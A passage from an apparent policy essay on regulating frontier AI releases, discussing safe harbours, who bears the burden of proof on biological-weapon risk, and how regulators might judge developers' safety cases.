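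Safe harbours give companies certainty and save officials from judging every case from scratch. They also protect companies that meet an outdated standard. In the biology example, a safe harbour based on the 200 questions would cover the developer that scored 70, even though its staff knew about the 130. Lawmakers could prevent this by denying protection to a developer that knows its model does better under other methods, and by having the standard expire after a year unless the agency renews it.

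A safe harbour needs a standard specific enough for developers to follow. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues considered such specific standards premature for most frontier AI requirements. For now, a safe harbour would suit reporting better than biological testing. Brundage and colleagues use the term for legal protection for auditors and researchers who examine AI systems in good faith, which would not protect developers.

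### The burden of proof and safety cases

If experts who examine a model are evenly split on whether it would give an attacker real help, the developer can release it when the regulator must prove that the risk is unacceptable, but not when the developer must prove that the risk is acceptable. EU law puts the burden on a provider that contests the 10^25 presumption, while California's Attorney General has to prove that a developer broke its own framework.

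There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the test results and the money for more tests. This also removes much of the incentive to avoid testing, because missing evidence then counts against the company. But nobody can prove beyond doubt that a model lacks an ability, so a strict standard could block almost every release, including models that would help researchers develop vaccines. A compromise would shift the burden to the developer only once its model had exceeded a warning score.

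A developer could meet that burden with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI has introduced. For biological weapons, the argument might consist of four claims:

1. An attacker could get little further with the model than with published sources.
2. If that is wrong, the safeguards would stop the attacker from getting the help.
3. Nobody could steal the weights and remove the safeguards.
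4. The company would notice if any of this changed.

If the evidence for the first claim is strong, the company hardly needs the second and third. The company probably couldn't support the first claim for the model that answered 130 questions with a database, so it would have to show that its safeguards and security were good enough. A reviewer can see which claim the decision depends on and concentrate on it. A fixed test doesn't show a reviewer where to concentrate, and it can become outdated without the company having to explain why the result still matters.

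The Model Report under the EU Code is already much like a safety case, because it must justify the release and state when the reasoning would no longer hold. But the company chooses the evidence and wants to release the model, so a long and polished report could persuade officials who lack the expertise to challenge it.

Schuett and colleagues assume that judging a safety case is much easier than writing detailed rules. That is plausible, but meat inspection gives reason for doubt. Government inspectors worked at every meat and poultry plant, but they could check only whether staff followed the plant's plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials at the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. An AI regulator would have far fewer cases to read, but each would require specialists in biology, computer security and model testing. The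 regulator could ask some of these specialists to write the strongest case against release, so that whoever makes the decision doesn't have to rely on the developer's argument alone.
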